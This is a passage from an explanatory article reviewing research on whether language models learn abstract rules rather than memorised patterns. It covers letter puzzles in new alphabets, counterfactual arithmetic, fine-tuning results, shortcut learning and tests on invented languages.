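Every prompt included the ordered list, but the researchers limited the models' answers to 10 tokens, which left no room to count along it. People had no such limit on their thinking. In a simpler test, the models could easily repeat a letter in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the order, but they had trouble moving backwards or two places forwards among the symbols. Stevenson and colleagues infer that the idea of an alphabet as an ordered list doesn't transfer easily to new alphabets. That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 3.5 could usually name a symbol's neighbours when asked directly.

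In a reply to similar findings, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles in a new alphabet by writing and running code that looked up each letter's position. Stevenson and colleagues correctly respond that children don't solve them that way. But a program that converts letters to positions, shifts the positions and converts them back to letters works for any alphabet, so it is an abstract rule even if the model needs a tool to apply it.

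These experiments follow earlier work on counterfactual tasks, which change a familiar convention. In base 9, for instance, 48 + 35 is 84, not 83. A 2023 study, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, found that models did much worse on such tasks. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, made a milder change, putting new names and numbers into school maths problems, and this also lowered models' scores. New numbers now seem to cause less trouble than new symbols. Without extended reasoning, the two Qwen3 models solved over 90% of the rewritten word problems, which had new settings as well as new numbers.

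### Stating the rule and training on it

Giving a model explicit rules can make it worse at familiar arithmetic. Yan and colleagues replaced a prompt to think step by step with one that explained column addition and gave worked examples. A second model judged how well Qwen2.5-7B carried digits, and this score fell from 74% to between 38 and 55%, depending on the version of the prompt. When Qwen had to explain addition in its own words first, it scored 72%. Llama 3.2 11B improved from 17% to 27% when it explained addition first. The worked examples or the required format may have caused some of the drop, since the prompt changed these along with the rule. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, similarly found that detailed rules in the prompt helped models with unfamiliar tasks but not with familiar ones.

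Fine-tuning on ordinary sums did not teach a rule that carried over to letters. Yan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B either to imitate solutions or to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones:

| Training | Correct with digits | Correct with letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 0.6% |
| Imitation, digit sums | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Preference, digit sums | 95.3% | 0.4% |
| Imitation, letter sums | 0.0% | 30.7% |
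| Preference, letter sums | 50.7% | 24.1% |

The paper describes preference training as reinforcement learning and concludes that it generalises better. However, preference training uses a prepared set of good and bad answers, and training on digits this way did not improve the model's performance with letters. Its clearer advantage was that the model trained on letters could still do half of the ordinary sums, while the imitation-trained model could do none. Eurus2-7B-PRIME, a maths model that was actually trained with reinforcement learning, got 94.1% of digit sums and 1.0% of letter sums right.

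Leaving a gap in the training data shows more directly what a model has learned. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sums of numbers below 100, but left out a square of 441 sums around 50 + 50. The model correctly answered left-out sums near the edge of the square but failed on those in the middle. When the left-out sums were scattered at random instead, it got every one right, even with fewer training examples. Training the model on written steps changed which sums it failed on but did not eliminate the failures. It could then do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, because the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column never appeared in its training data.

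One remedy was rule-following fine-tuning, in which each training example included a short program for column addition and the model had to quote the line it was using at every step. Llama-2-7B, trained this way on numbers of up to five digits, got 91% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% after training on written steps alone. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 examples to exceed 95% on 12-digit sums. Both models are now old, but the result shows that training can extend a procedure well beyond the lengths in the examples.

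More varied training data can make a model more likely to learn a shortcut. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model from scratch to solve chains of up to five calculations without writing any steps. When the calculations were always listed in the order they had to be done, the model solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. When the training data listed them in shuffled order, it solved only about 40% of five-step problems.

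The second model had learned to add and subtract the numbers as they appear. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is right. If the middle line is b = 10 − a instead, it gives 6 + 2 + 10 + 4 = 22, but the correct answer is 6. On five-step problems in the usual order, the model got 92% right when no line subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 3% when four did. Lines that subtract a variable barely reduced the first model's accuracy.

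### Evidence of rules in new cases

Some evidence suggests that models don't rely only on memorised patterns. Nunes and colleagues found that four older models applied rules sensibly to newly written cases. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B, varying the instructions and sometimes reversing the answer scale so that 1 meant strong agreement instead of strong disagreement. Both the wording and the purpose of a rule still affected every model's judgements, so their answers didn't depend only on particular numbers or instructions. The typical correlation with people's average judgements was about 0.91. But the new cases were online by then, so only the older models had been tested on cases that couldn't have been in their training data.

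A test with a time limit gave more mixed results. People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose than people who have to wait. When a model replies with a single number, it does the same amount of computing whatever the prompt says about time. The stated limit didn't affect the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their answers as people do. Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that these two models may have memorised the human results, because the study was already public.

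Invented languages take models further from their training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described such languages in ordinary English, without sample sentences. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without extended reasoning, none of which was a leading system in late 2026.

In one task, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. When GPT-4o was asked for an ordinary English story, rare pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its typical output. When it was told that the listed pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the figure was 57%. OLMo and Qwen showed a similar contrast, but the Llama model did not. These three models were therefore responding to what the prompt said about the letters, not just repeating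 them. Other tasks required an extra, irrelevant verb or a translation that shared no characters with the prompt. Some models' translations matched the answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues present this as proof that models can form some abstractions, which is well supported, and do not claim that models reason in general. The exact translations are stronger evidence than the use of a list of letter pairs, which takes little abstraction. However, an exact translation shows only that a model could follow a new rule at least once, not that it does so reliably.

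### A missing rule or a failure to carry it out?

A model that knows how to add may still fail on long sums because small mistakes accumulate. If it gets each column right with probability p and any mistake spoils the answer, its accuracy on n columns is pⁿ. With p = 0.75, that is 56% for two columns and 0.4% for 19. Yan and colleagues report two sets of results for Qwen2.5-7B on letter sums, which can be compared with this prediction for a length near the middle of each range:

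| Digits per number | First set | Prediction | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55% | 56% | 29% |
| 4–6 | 24% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 7–9 | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| 10–12 | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| 13–16 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The first set of results looks like the work of a model that applies the rule to every column and makes a mistake a quarter of the time. Accuracy in the second set falls far too quickly to fit that explanation. Because the two sets conflict, they can't settle the question, but they show why an overall score of 7.5% on mostly long sums is weak evidence that the model lacks the rule. Some of the errors may also come from how the model reads the letters, since it may process a string such as "dcce" in chunks of several letters. Testing single columns would show how much of the failure comes from length, and putting spaces between the letters would show how much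 comes from this chunking.

The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on letter sums got 97% right with one to three digits, 69% with four to six and none with 13 or more. It had clearly learned what the letters meant. By the same formula, its accuracy per column fell from about 98% to 93% between the two shortest ranges, so longer strings seem to have made each step harder as well as adding steps.

When Yan and colleagues gave the ordinary digits new values, so that 0 might stand for 1, accuracy on sums of one to three digits was 1.3%, compared with 55% when they used letters instead. The sums were equally short, so length can't explain the difference. The old meanings of the digits probably interfered, much as a familiar riddle interferes with an altered one.

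The kind of mistake can also help distinguish the two explanations. After rule-following fine-tuning, the models of Hu and colleagues always chose the right line of the program but sometimes executed it incorrectly, removing two digits from a list instead of one. Lin and colleagues found a different pattern when GPT-4o had to answer without writing out its steps. Its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the lines subtracted a variable, yet it scored higher than that on nine-step problems without such lines. Accumulated execution errors should have made the longer problems harder, so GPT-4o more likely used a method that works only when the numbers can be combined in order.
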